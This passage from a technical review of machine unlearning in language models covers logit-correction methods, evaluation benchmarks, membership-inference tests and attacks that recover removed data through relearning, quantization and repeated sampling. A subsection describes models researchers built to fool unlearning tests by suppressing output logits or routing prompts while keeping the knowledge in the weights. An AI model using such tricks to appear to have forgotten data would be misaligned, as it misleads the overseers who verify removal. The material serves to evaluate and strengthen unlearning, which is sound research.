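All four methods have to be in place before training starts. For a model that already exists, Merchant and Levy (2026), in *Divergence Decoding*, leave the weights alone and correct the logits with the help of two small models. One of these, p, has trained on the forget set, and the other, q, only on the retain set. The difference between them estimates what the forget set contributed. If P is the large model and ℓ stands for a model's logits, then

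corrected logits = ℓ_P + α · (ℓ_q − ℓ_p),

where α sets the strength of the correction. This is equivalent to multiplying each of the large model's probabilities by (q/p)^α and rescaling the results to sum to 1.

Suppose the forget set includes the fact that an author's father was a florist, and the model has to complete "Her father worked as a". For simplicity, assume only three tokens are possible.

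| Token | Logit from P | Logit from p | Logit from q | Original probability | With α = 1 | With α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| florist | 5 | 4 | 1 | 94% | 42% | 14% |
| teacher | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5% | 42% | 63% |
| doctor | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2% | 16% | 23% |

The small models disagree only about "florist", so the correction lowers that token's logit and leaves the other two in the same proportion to each other. At α = 2, the probability of "florist" falls to 3.5%. If a retrained model would give it 14%, then 3.5% is too low and could itself be a sign that someone had removed the fact.

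Merchant and Levy give an example of why this matters. A bank might want a model without knowledge of the 2008 financial crisis, to test how it would have made decisions before the crisis. The test would be misleading if the model assigned a crisis a lower probability than people did at the time.

The method was tested on TOFU, the benchmark about fictional authors, using one model with eight billion parameters and two with one billion each. The overall score combines forgetting, privacy and general usefulness, and higher is better.

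| Model | Overall | Forgetting | Privacy | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Retrained | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 1.03 |
| Divergence Decoding, α = 1.5 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Divergence Decoding, ranked version | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Divergence Decoding, distilled | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| NPO | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| RMU | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.69 |

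The ranked version suppresses a fixed number of tokens on which the models diverge most. It scores higher overall than the retrained model because it forgets much more, which makes it a worse approximation to retraining. The version with α = 1.5 is within 0.03 of the retrained model on all three parts of the score.

However, the privacy score fell to 0.53 at α = 1 and 0.73 at α = 2. For models with three billion parameters, the best α was about 1.2. α therefore needs some tuning, but an operator normally has no retrained model to tune it against.

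On news articles from MUSE, another removal benchmark, Divergence Decoding was slightly better than the strongest earlier methods at forgetting the answers to short questions. It was less effective at preventing verbatim recitation, but simple filters can work well for that.

### The cost of correction, and the distilled version

Running two models with n parameters alongside one with N parameters increases the compute for each token by a fraction of about 2n/N. This is 25% for the TOFU models and would be about 3% for a 70-billion-parameter model with the same two smaller models. Merchant and Levy ran the models in parallel on separate chips, so most replies took less than 0.1% longer.

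The operator also has to train the small models, which in these experiments meant fine-tuning them on the benchmark's data. To remove the influence of documents in the large model's pretraining data, the operator would need a small model pretrained without those documents. Training it could take a lot of compute, but much less than retraining the large model.

Divergence Decoding on its own doesn't change the large model, so the original weights still hold the forgotten data. An employee or a thief with access to those weights can run the model without the correction. The small model p has also trained on the forget set, so the company has to keep it secure too.

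Merchant and Levy distil the corrected outputs into the original large model so that it can run without the helper models. They fine-tune it on the forget set to match the corrected probabilities. When they asked the same TOFU questions repeatedly, the distilled model leaked forgotten answers about as often as the retrained model.

This changes the weights, but it doesn't give the isolation that Quan and colleagues designed into PURGE, because the student starts from weights that the forgotten records influenced and then trains on those records again.

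Distillation saves compute only if people use the model enough. With N = 8 billion, n = 1 billion, a forget set of one million tokens and ten passes over it, Merchant and Levy's formula gives a break-even point of about 130 million tokens. A company that expects less usage than that would save compute by keeping the correction.

### A conditional bound on corrected outputs

Dine and Furon (2026) prove a bound for corrections of this kind in *Behavioral Guarantees for Proxy Based Unlearning*. They call p and q proxies because p stands in for the distribution of answers in all the data and q for the distribution in the retained data. The bound uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when the two are equal.

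Write r for the true distribution of answers in the retained data, f for the original model and u for the corrected one, with correction strength η in place of α. Averaged over inputs,

KL(r‖u) = KL(r‖f) + Z(η) + η · [KL(r‖q) − KL(r‖p)].

Z(η) comes from rescaling the corrected probabilities to sum to 1. It equals the average of log Σ f · (q/p)^η, where the sum runs over the possible answers. Z is zero when η is zero. If the correction is useful, Z falls below zero as η increases, then rises back to zero at a value called η_max. The operator can find η_max from the outputs of the three models, without a retrained model.

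If q is at least as close to r as p is, the bracket is zero or negative, and a correction of up to η_max leaves the model no further from r, on average, than the original was. If the florist question were the only input, η_max would be about 1.2, so the result would not cover a correction of 1.5.

Dine and Furon found cases where the condition on the proxies fails, especially when the proxies are poor, although it sounds easy to satisfy. An operator can test the condition only partly, on the retained data. If the condition fails this test, the method sets η to zero and leaves the model unchanged.

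Because the bound is an average over inputs, it doesn't protect any particular record. An average divergence of 0.001 over a million inputs would allow a divergence of 10 on a hundred of them, and those could be the records someone asked to delete. The bound also concerns only outputs, and it compares them with the true distribution r, which a retrained model only approximates.

All of Dine and Furon's experiments use image classifiers. In one, a classifier had learned to tell vehicles from animals, and they removed the aeroplanes from its training data. Their best proxies cut the average divergence from a retrained model on the aeroplane pictures from 5.0 to 0.48, in about 5% of the retraining time. None of the six fine-tuning methods they compared got below 2.7 with up to 10% of the retraining time. But two independently retrained classifiers differed by only 0.010, so the corrected model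 was still easy to tell apart from a retrained one.

Dine and Furon argue that their results also apply to several existing methods that correct language models' logits. But in generated text, the divergences at successive tokens add up, so an average of 0.01 per token, measured on text drawn from r, becomes 5 over a 500-token reply.

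## Testing removal against retrained models

When a removal method has no full proof, the best evidence that it works comes from comparing the models it produces with models that never trained on the forget set. Retraining twice gives two different models, so a tester needs several retrained models to judge what counts as close.

### Matched models with and without the forget set

A thorough test has four steps.

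1. Train several models on all the data, changing only the random seed.
2. Train several more on the retain set alone, with the same architecture, settings and amount of training.
3. Apply the removal method to each model from step 1.
4. Measure every model on the same questions, and compare the gap between the two groups with the gaps among the retrained models.

Suppose three models retrained without a record have losses of 3.0, 3.3 and 3.6 on it. A loss of 3.4 after removal is within this range, though a tester who had trained only the first model would see an error of 0.4. A loss of 2.0 suggests that some of the record's influence remains. A loss of 6.0 is also a failure because it is far above the retrained models' losses.

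The two groups of models differ only in the forget set and the removal step, so any gap larger than the retraining noise must come from one of these. This comparison requires a lot of training, so most tests use small models or remove only data added in fine-tuning.

### TOFU

In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5 on all 4,000 pairs, then tried to remove 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. The reference was the same pretrained model fine-tuned only on the remaining authors. Because the authors are invented, the pretraining data can't contain them, so a short fine-tuning run is enough to produce a reference model trained without the removed authors.

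The main measure is the truth ratio, which for each question is the average probability the model assigns to five wrong answers divided by the probability it assigns to a reworded correct answer, with both adjusted for length. If a model assigns 0.6 to the correct statement that an author writes historical fiction and an average of 0.3 to statements naming other genres, the ratio is 0.5. The correct answer is reworded because a removal method may lower the probability of only the exact sentence used in training.

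A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the truth ratios of the model after removal with those of the reference. It finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions and calculates a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. Maini and colleagues call this p-value "forget quality" and treat a high value as a sign of strong forgetting.

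None of the four simple removal methods scored above 0.05 when removing two authors. With larger forget sets, some methods scored well, but the resulting models were unusable. One model ended its answer to a question about a novelist's future plans with "running running running".

A high p-value can also mean that the test had too little data. Two authors provide only 40 questions, and by the usual large-sample formula the two distributions must differ by about 30 percentage points somewhere before p falls below 0.05. With 20 authors and 400 questions, the required difference is about 10 points. The same imperfect removal can therefore get a better score on a smaller forget set. The test also ignores which ratio belongs to which question, so a model that still knows one author and has forgotten too much about another could match the reference overall.

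Forget quality uses a single reference model, so it doesn't measure how much results vary between retraining runs. The organisers of a 2023 unlearning competition recommended training and treating more than 500 copies, but Maini and colleagues considered that infeasible for language models. Researchers still use the score. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) calculates it over all the authors removed in a series of requests, to detect whether data deleted earlier resurfaces.

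### MUSE

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests eight removal methods on models with seven billion parameters. It uses two forget sets of real text, BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. The retain set for the books comes from a fan-written encyclopedia about the series.

Two of the scores measure what the model can still produce. VerbMem gives the model the start of a forgotten passage and measures how much its continuation overlaps with the original. KnowMem does the same for answers to questions about the text. Lower is better on both, so a model that outputs nonsense gets an excellent score. Yoon and colleagues object to this kind of flaw.

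PrivLeak does use a retrained model. It starts from an AUC, which here is the probability that a random passage from the forget set looks less familiar to the model than a random passage the model never trained on. Familiarity depends on the probabilities of the passage's least likely tokens. The score is

PrivLeak = (AUC after removal − AUC of the retrained model) / AUC of the retrained model.

If the retrained model has an AUC of 0.5, as expected, then an AUC of 0.2 after removal gives −0.6, which means the forgotten passages still look too familiar. An AUC of 0.8 gives +0.6, which means they look suspiciously unfamiliar.

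Most of the eight methods reduced recitation and factual recall to some degree, but only one avoided severe leakage by this measure. A single PrivLeak figure needs some caution because, as *EvoMU* (2026) notes, results of the underlying membership test can vary widely with the random sample of passages.

### OpenUnlearning

*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) combines TOFU, MUSE and a third benchmark in one software package and tests how well scores detect whether a model has knowledge of the forget set. For TOFU, the researchers trained 30 models on the forget set, sometimes in the form of biographies or reworded questions, and 30 on similar material without it. The truth ratio ranked a model with the knowledge above one without it in 95% of pairs, compared with 79% for word overlap with the correct answer. Extraction strength, which measures how little of a text the model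 needs before it can complete the rest, reached 92% and held up best overall when the researchers compressed or retrained the models.

They then compared eight removal methods on TOFU. The table shows the retrained model and four of these methods. Gradient difference raises the loss on the forget set while training normally on the retain set. SimNPO is a variant of NPO.

| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Usefulness | Overall |
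|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 |

The retrained model scores only 0.31 for forgetting because it can still guess many answers. Gradient difference scores 0.97, and both this gap and its very low privacy score, which is based on membership tests, show how far it is from retraining.

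The overall score is the harmonic mean of the other three, so a low value on any of them pulls it down, but it doesn't measure closeness to retraining. A method with 0.6 for forgetting and 0.9 for both privacy and usefulness would get about 0.77, well above the retrained model, even though a method with 0.31, 0.9 and 0.9 would match that model more closely. The ranked version of Divergence Decoding beat the retrained model in the same way.

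| Score | Benchmark | Best possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Forget quality | TOFU | Truth ratios distributed like the retrained model's |
| VerbMem and KnowMem | MUSE | No overlap with the forgotten text or answers |
| PrivLeak | MUSE | Same AUC as the retrained model |
| Forgetting | OpenUnlearning | No sign of the forgotten knowledge |
| Privacy | OpenUnlearning | Same membership results as the retrained model |

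Dorna and colleagues ran 27 trials of each method to find good settings, and chose among them using only the forgetting and usefulness scores. They left out the privacy score because calculating it requires a retrained model, which an operator normally doesn't have.

### Membership inference with reference models

The membership tests in these benchmarks apply one rule to every record, such as a threshold on the loss. The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) instead builds a separate test for each record, using models trained with and without that record. In *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) adapted LiRA to test removal and called the result U-LiRA.

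1. Train many models on datasets that include the record, and apply the removal method to each.
2. Train many models on the same datasets without the record.
3. Calculate a score for the record in every model, based on the probability of its correct label, and fit a bell curve to each group's scores.
4. Calculate the same score in the model under test, and see which curve fits it better.

Suppose the scores average 2 after removal and 0 after retraining, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the model under test scores 1.5, the normal curve for removal has a height of 0.352 at that score, and the curve for retraining has a height of 0.130. The attack then gives a probability of 0.352 / (0.352 + 0.130), or 73%, that the model was once trained on the record.

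Testing each record separately can reveal differences that are lost in an average. For example, an easy record might have a loss of 0.2 in retrained models and 0.5 after removal, while a hard one has a loss of 3.3 in retrained models and 3.0 after removal. The average is 1.75 in both cases. But if losses vary by only about 0.1 between training runs, a tester can easily tell the models apart using either record alone.

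Hayes and colleagues trained 256 image classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10 and removed 40 sets of 200 pictures from each, which gave 10,240 models. Before removal, both U-LiRA and the best attack with a single rule for all pictures were right more than 78% of the time. After removal with the two best methods, the simpler attack fell below 55%, close to the 50% of a random guess, while U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large as the simpler attack's. The removal methods ranked in a similar order under both attacks, so the simpler one can still help someone choose between them.

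Some forgotten pictures became easier to identify after removal. So did many retained pictures, including nearly 70% of them with one method. The retained pictures probably became easier to identify because many removal methods train the model further on the retained data, which makes it fit that data more closely.

The same researchers fine-tuned PaLM 2, a Google language model, on 1,000 ordinary prompts with responses and 300 they had written themselves. Of the 300, 100 contained random strings, 100 contained invented private details and 100 contained false answers. They then tried to remove one group at a time, either by raising the loss on it or by training further on the remaining data. The U-LiRA attack's accuracy stayed above 80% except on the random strings. These were hard to detect after two passes of further training on the remaining data, but by the tenth pass the attack worked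 as well as it had before removal.

This comparison wasn't perfectly matched because the reference models had trained on none of the three groups, while the others had trained on all three and then had one removed. Some of the attack's success may therefore come from the 200 examples in the other two groups. Reference models trained on everything except the removed group would settle this.

*Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) also argues for testing individual records and including forget sets that are hard to remove. The main obstacle is the number of models that must be trained. According to *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026), LiRA typically requires dozens of models trained under matching conditions. A newer attack, RMIA, requires only a few because it compares the record with many other texts, but training even a few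 large language models takes a lot of compute.

### Strong attacks on pretrained language models

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of this kind in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*. They pretrained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to one billion parameters on web text. Without applying any removal, they tested how well LiRA could identify training records using 128 reference models.

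The attack did slightly better than chance. The AUC is the probability that a random training record gets a higher membership score than a random record from outside the training data. When models trained on each text once, with the usual amount of data for their size, the AUC was always below 0.7. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest model. Repeating the data made the attack stronger. For a model with 140 million parameters, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten.

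An attack with an AUC of 0.553 on a model known to contain the records provides little evidence about removal, because it would nearly fail even if the operator had removed nothing. A tester should therefore first check that the attack succeeds on the original model. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) finds that LiRA's advantage also shrinks a great deal on models trained with standard precautions against overfitting, though LiRA can still rank records by risk.

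An attack can perform well on average and still be unreliable on individual records. Hayes and colleagues trained 127 models with 302 million parameters on the same 500,000 texts, changing only the seed that set the order of the data. The attack's AUC was a steady 0.75. But with the threshold set for 2% false positives, its answers for 18.4% of the training records were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips: it identified such a record in about half of the models and missed it in the rest. Testing only one model after removal can therefore be misleading about any particular record.

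The attack identified texts from late in training more easily, so part of this variation probably comes from the random seed changing when each record appeared in training. The researchers also found no correlation between how easily the attack identified a text and how easily they could get the model to reproduce it, which is a reason to test both.

### Why a failed attack doesn't establish a small ε

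An (ε, δ) certificate limits how accurately any test can tell retrained models from models after removal, so one successful attack can show that ε is large. When δ is negligible and the two kinds of model are equally common, no test's accuracy can exceed e^ε/(1 + e^ε). An attack with 80% accuracy rules out any ε below ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4, while one with 55% accuracy rules out only values below 0.2.

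Neither figure is an upper limit. If U-LiRA raises the advantage from 5 percentage points to between 10 and 15, the lowest possible ε for the same models rises from 0.2 to between 0.4 and 0.6. A better attack could raise it further.

Even the best attack's accuracy may be close to 50% when ε has to be enormous. Suppose a removal method works perfectly in 99% of runs and does nothing in the other 1%, leaving a model that recites the record it was supposed to forget. If retrained models never recite the record, the best attack guesses "retrained" unless it sees the recitation, and is right 50.5% of the time. But no finite ε gives a certificate with δ below 0.01, because the probability of recitation is 0.01 after removal and zero after retraining.

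Establishing a limit takes many runs, even for one fixed test. At ε = 1 and a 1% false positive rate, for example, the true positive rate can be at most 2.7%. If the test never gives a positive result, a tester needs about 110 independent removal runs to conclude with 95% confidence that the true positive rate is that low. The conclusion would not apply to other tests.

*The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022) also points out that a record on which membership inference fails today can become vulnerable after other people's records are removed. Anyone who had taken the failed attack as proof of removal would then have to say that the record was no longer removed, although nothing had been done to it.

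### Facts that survive in other words

Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, built a controlled test of both the removal methods and the criteria for judging them. They ran it on nine language models from five families, with 360 million to 1.7 billion parameters, using five seeds for each model. They call each of the 45 combinations of model and seed a cell.

In every cell, the researchers trained the model further on ordinary text mixed with eight made-up facts, each in three wordings. Four facts were to be forgotten and four retained. They trained a reference model the same way, but without the four facts to be forgotten. Including facts to retain stopped a method from succeeding by going back to the original model. They then applied several removal methods at different strengths, which gave 820 candidate models, with 20 in some cells and 16 in others.

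They measured loss in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. If a model assigns probability p to an answer, its loss is −ln p nats, so each extra nat means the probability is lower by a factor of e, about 2.7.

Researchers often judge candidates by how closely their outputs match the retrained model's on the wordings used in training and removal. When Yang and Yeung tested the candidates that did well by this criterion on new wordings, they found that the candidates had learned to avoid particular sentences but retained the facts. The loss on the facts meant to be forgotten was on average 2.82 nats lower than on facts the models had never learned (95% confidence interval 2.48 to 3.16), which corresponds to about 17 times the probability.

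Methods that fine-tune a model to change its answers were especially prone to this. Methods that edit the weights more directly, such as subtracting the change caused by training on the forgotten facts, carried over better to new wordings but did more damage to the retained facts.

### How many comparison facts a test needs

Yang and Yeung screened candidate models for leftover knowledge without using a retrained model. For each forgotten fact, they measured the difference between the candidate's loss and the loss of the model before it was trained on any of the facts. They did the same for similar made-up facts that were not in any model's training data. If the differences for the forgotten facts rank clearly lower than those for the made-up facts, the candidate retains some knowledge of the forgotten facts, and the screen rejects it.

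The number of facts limits what such a ranking can show. With four forgotten and four comparison facts, there are

8! / (4! × 4!) = 70

ways for the forgotten facts to occupy four of the eight ranks. If the candidate treats both kinds alike, each way is equally likely. The strongest possible result, with all four forgotten facts at the bottom, therefore happens by chance one time in 70, and the p-value can't go below 1.4%.

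That would be enough for a single candidate at the usual 5% threshold. But with 20 independent tests at 5% each, the chance of at least one false rejection is 64%. Yang and Yeung used Holm's correction, which allows no rejections unless the smallest p-value is at most 5%/20, or 0.25%. A test with four comparison facts can never produce a p-value that small, however much the candidate retains.

| Comparison facts | Possible sets of ranks | Smallest p-value | Can it reject one of 20 candidates? |
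|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 70 | 1.4% | No |
| 7 | 330 | 0.30% | No |
| 8 | 495 | 0.20% | Yes |
| 16 | 4,845 | 0.02% | Yes |

The screen rejected none of the 820 candidates when it used four comparison facts but 498 when it used 16, so someone who ran only the four-fact version might have reported that every candidate passed.

Adding comparison facts takes very little computation because the tester only has to run the models on them, whereas adding forgotten facts would change the training. If the forget set had only one fact, the tester would need at least 399 comparison facts to have any chance of rejecting one of 20 candidates. Even then, the test could miss a small amount of leftover knowledge.

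The number of retrained models also limits how small the p-value can be. If a tester ranks one model after removal against n retrained models, the smallest one-sided p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a result at the 5% level needs at least 19 retrainings. Three removal runs and three retrainings can also reach exactly 5%, because there are 20 ways to divide six ranks into two groups of three.

### A certificate that the retrained model fails

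On wordings that Yang and Yeung had withheld until the final check, the screen rejected the pre-removal model in all 45 cells and accepted the retrained reference in 44. The screen is therefore good at detecting failed removal, but passing it doesn't establish that removal succeeded, because it tests only for evidence that a candidate retains too much.

To show that two models are equivalent, a tester has to set a tolerance and show that they differ by less. A natural tolerance is the amount by which retrained models differ from each other. Yang and Yeung retrained the reference three times in one cell from each family and compared the losses on each fact. The 90th percentile of the differences ranged from 0.82 to 2.92 nats across the five families, with a median of 0.93. Even two properly retrained models can therefore differ by a factor of 2.5 in the probability they give a fact. Of the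 322 candidates that passed the screen, only 28% were demonstrably within 0.93 nats of the never-learned level.

They also tried a stricter certificate. A candidate had to pass the screen, have a loss of at most 0.5 nats on the retained facts, and pass a "round trip" test. They taught the candidate the forgotten facts again, and its outputs on other text then had to be within 0.5 nats of those of the model before removal. They reasoned that relearning the facts would not hide lasting damage from a poor removal method.

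Only three of the 820 candidates passed, but the retrained reference also passed in only one of 45 cells. The model before removal had trained on the retained facts, yet it met the limit for them in only four cells, and its median loss on them was 1.2 nats. The thresholds were too strict for models trained this way, so the certificate results are weak evidence about how well removal worked.

Yang and Yeung then set new thresholds relative to the reference and its retraining noise. This time 38 candidates passed, in 15 of the 45 cells, and the certificate was inconclusive in the other 30. The best candidate in each of the 15 cells was on average 0.80 nats from the reference on new wordings of the forgotten facts. The candidates chosen by the usual criterion in the same cells were 5.17 nats away. This comparison favours the new certificate because the certificate selects for closeness on these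 same measurements.

Of the 38 candidates, 29 came from the Qwen family, which had the noisiest retraining and therefore the largest tolerance, 2.92 nats. That tolerance allowed the probability of a fact to differ by a factor of 18. When Yang and Yeung applied the smallest tolerance, 0.82 nats, to every family, only four candidates passed. Noisy training makes a removal method look better under this kind of test. Three retrainings also give only a rough estimate of the noise.

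### When the comparison facts are the wrong reference

Facts that no model has learned can stand in for a retrained model only if retraining would leave the forgotten facts equally unknown, which it doesn't on TOFU. Yang and Yeung found that the retrained model had a loss of about 0.5 to 2 nats on the forgotten answers, compared with around 8 for new questions, because much of the forgotten answers could be predicted from the style of the remaining data. The screen rejected all 16 candidates for each of three seeds, and would presumably reject a perfectly retrained model too.

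They prove that, under certain assumptions, someone without a retrained model can reliably choose the right candidate only if the available measurements determine how much knowledge a retrained model would contain. As in the theorem of Radić and colleagues, the same measurements can be consistent with different retrained models.

A tester can check for this problem beforehand by putting the related retained evidence in the original base model's prompt and measuring how well the model infers the forgotten fact. In an experiment that varied how easily the facts could be inferred, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the real effect of retraining.

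### Changing the logits to pass the tests

Yang and Yeung also built models designed to produce misleading test results. For the simplest one, they subtracted 10 from the logits of the tokens in the forgotten answers but left the weights, and all the knowledge in them, unchanged. If the model originally gave such a token a probability of 90%, this reduces it to about 0.04%, which is a cross-entropy loss of 7.8 nats.

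This model passed the screen in 28 of 45 cells, since the screen can't detect when a model seems to know too little. Also requiring the loss to be close to the retrained model's ruled out most of these cases. But in 12 of the 45 cells, subtracting 10 happened to put the loss within the tolerance, and the model passed every test that relies only on its outputs. The researchers used the same number everywhere, but someone who knew roughly what loss a retrained model would have could choose a better number for each fact.

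Another deceptive model sent any prompt that mentioned a forgotten subject to the base model and every other prompt to the model with the knowledge. It passed the screen in ten cells and failed in the other 35 because the two models had slightly different losses on unfamiliar facts, a difference that a more careful deceiver could try to remove. Yang and Yeung therefore limit their certificate to methods that nobody designed to pass it. They expect that the model with the altered logits would relearn the facts almost immediately if briefly retrained, which would expose it.

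## Attacks that recover removed data

Yang and Yeung's doctored models passed tests of their outputs alone, but an attacker can also train a model further, compress its weights or ask it the same question a hundred times. If this recovers content that a model retrained without the data would not produce, an approximate removal method has left some of the data's influence behind. Attackers can also recover deleted text after exact removal if they kept a copy of the old model. The removal may still be perfect, because its guarantee covers only the new model.

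### Relearning

In the simplest relearning attack, someone briefly fine-tunes the treated model on the forget set and measures how much of the content returns. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, tried this on Yi-6B, a six-billion-parameter model, after removing scientific abstracts and computer code. The original model was 78.9% accurate on this material. One removal method, which raised the loss on the forget set while holding the model's other outputs steady, reduced accuracy to between 66% and 71%. A single pass of fine-tuning over the forget set brought it back to about 77%.

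After long series of removal requests, some models failed on the retained data as well as the removed data. Relearning restored many of these models, but adversarial prompts, quantization and five worked examples in the prompt did not. A tester who tried only those easier attacks might have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

Attackers can sometimes recover removed data without the forgotten text. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) almost completely restored the performance of models treated with two unlearning methods, one of them RMU, by training them on unrelated data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that harmless text revives forgotten content mainly when its sentences are structured like those in the forgotten text, and that a similar topic matters less.

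Newer methods resist relearning better but don't fully prevent it. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) finds that removal mostly changes the directions in which a model's internal activations vary most, and that further training easily reverses those changes. Its method instead changes directions in which they vary less, and less knowledge returns. The method in *BLADE* (2026) hid forgotten TOFU answers better than seven others in a three-billion-parameter model, as scored by an AI judge. One pass of further training on the forget set still weakened its results.

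### Comparing relearning with a retrained model

Fine-tuning on the forget set also teaches its content, so even a model that never saw the records can learn them. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) shows this with image classifiers. A classifier retrained without one class of CIFAR-10 pictures had 0% accuracy on that class, but a relearning attack raised this to about 66%. The same attack raised accuracy to only about 24% on a classifier treated with SCRUB, an approximate removal method. Counting recovery as failure would therefore rank retraining below SCRUB, even though retraining removes the class's influence completely.

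A useful test measures how much faster the treated model recovers than one retrained without the removed data, when both are trained further on the same data with the same learning rate and number of steps. *UnAct* (2026) makes this comparison for an image transformer. After five steps, accuracy on the forgotten class was 87.3% with one removal method, 33.6% with another and 0.0% for the retrained model, so both methods had clearly left some information about the class in the model.

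The relearning run can spoil the comparison. In *UnAct*, 50 steps with only one forgotten picture per step reduced the retrained model's accuracy on retained pictures to 4.4% on one dataset, so the paper draws no conclusion from that setting. Results also vary between datasets. In *UNO* (2025), every treated image generator recovered less than the retrained one on handwritten digits but more on photographs of faces.

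*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) tests Llama 2 on TOFU and includes a control model retrained without the forgotten data. Models unlearned with the paper's method relearned the forgotten answers more slowly than those unlearned with NPO or gradient ascent, but faster than the retrained model. Xu and colleagues measured recovery against the original model instead, so their 77% figure does not show how much a retrained Yi-6B would have learned from the same pass.

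Fine-tuning a model on removed facts can teach it those facts again, which makes it hard to tell whether they were still in the weights. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, reduced this problem without retraining a model from scratch. They fine-tuned treated models on some of the removed facts and tested them on others that could not be inferred from the first group. For example, learning one stranger's birthday doesn't help anyone guess another's. The attack recovered 88% of the models' accuracy before removal. Since the training never included the tested facts, most of that knowledge must still have been in the weights.

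These facts came from pretraining. Deeb and Roger's results also suggest that tests on facts added by fine-tuning, as in TOFU, may make removal methods look more robust than they are.

### Quantization

Companies often store weights at lower precision (quantization) to make models cheaper to run. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that quantization can undo removal without further training. The table shows how much of the Harry Potter books the models could continue word for word, measured by MUSE's VerbMem score, before and after rounding each weight to one of 16 values (4 bits).

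| Model | Full precision | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 85.3 |
| Retrained | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| Gradient difference | 0.0 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent, other outputs held steady | 13.0 | 75.6 |
| NPO with training on the retain set | 0.4 | 66.0 |
| NPO, other outputs held steady | 12.4 | 70.9 |

The retrained model's score barely changed, so quantization doesn't by itself make a model recite the books. The recovered text must come from influence that the removal methods left in the weights. Zhang and colleagues estimate that, across the methods designed to keep the model useful, models retained 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% at 4 bits. Quantizing to 8 bits had little effect.

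Zhang and colleagues explain this by the small size of the changes that removal makes to the weights. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.8, so the 4-bit values are 0.1 apart, and removal changes another weight from 0.32 to 0.31. Both round to 0.3, so the change disappears. With 8 bits, the values are 0.00625 apart, and the two weights round to different numbers. *QUAIL* (2026) gives the same explanation. The explanation is only rough, because a few weights lie so close to a rounding boundary that even a small change becomes a jump of 0.1 in 4-bit values.

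Larger changes to the weights survive rounding better but can damage the model. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate and restricted the changes to the parts of the network most relevant to the forget set. This kept the score for NPO with retain-set training at 0.0 after 4-bit rounding, but the model's full-precision score on questions about the retained material fell from 57.0 to 46.1.

A newer method, from *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), resists this attack well. At 4-bit precision, its VerbMem scores are 5.8 on MUSE's news articles and 0.9 on the books. However, Zhang and colleagues' retrained models scored 18.5 and 13.6 at the same precision, so the method seems to suppress the text more than retraining would.

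### Rephrased and repeated questions

Some attacks need only ordinary access to a chatbot. Doshi and Stickland tested models on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, and found that rephrasing a question or adding five examples to the prompt could raise accuracy more than tenfold.

Asking the same question repeatedly can also work. Most benchmarks take only the model's most probable answer, but deployed chatbots usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, therefore generated 200 answers to every question and calculated the chance that at least one of k answers would reveal the forgotten fact. If c of the n answers reveal it, the estimate is

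1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. With two revealing answers out of 200, the chance is 1% for one attempt and 87% for 128.

The next table shows the average over TOFU's forgotten questions for a one-billion-parameter Llama model. RULE, Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method, repeatedly samples answers during removal and adds the revealing ones to the forget set.

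| Model | One answer | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.8% | 88.6% |
| Retrained | 16.9% | 62.2% |
| Gradient difference | 26.1% | 83.5% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 74.5% |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 55.2% |
| RULE | 0.1% | 4.1% |

Reisizadeh and colleagues treat any leak as a failure, which makes sense if the goal is that the content never appears. If the goal is to remove the data's influence, the target is the retrained model's 62.2%. NPO exceeds that target by about 12 percentage points, and RULE is further from it than NPO is.

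A correct guess can easily look like a leak. In one example, a news article in the forget set reported that a Polish bus route to the town of Hel would change its number from 666 to 669. The model retrained without the article also produced 669 in one of 64 attempts.

### Extracting text from the old and new models

The attacks described so far use only the treated model. *Breaking the Gold Standard* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2025), later published as *Unlearned but Not Forgotten*, considers an attacker with access to the models before and after an exact removal. The attacker could have downloaded an open model before its developer replaced it, or saved the original model's logits during an earlier attack.

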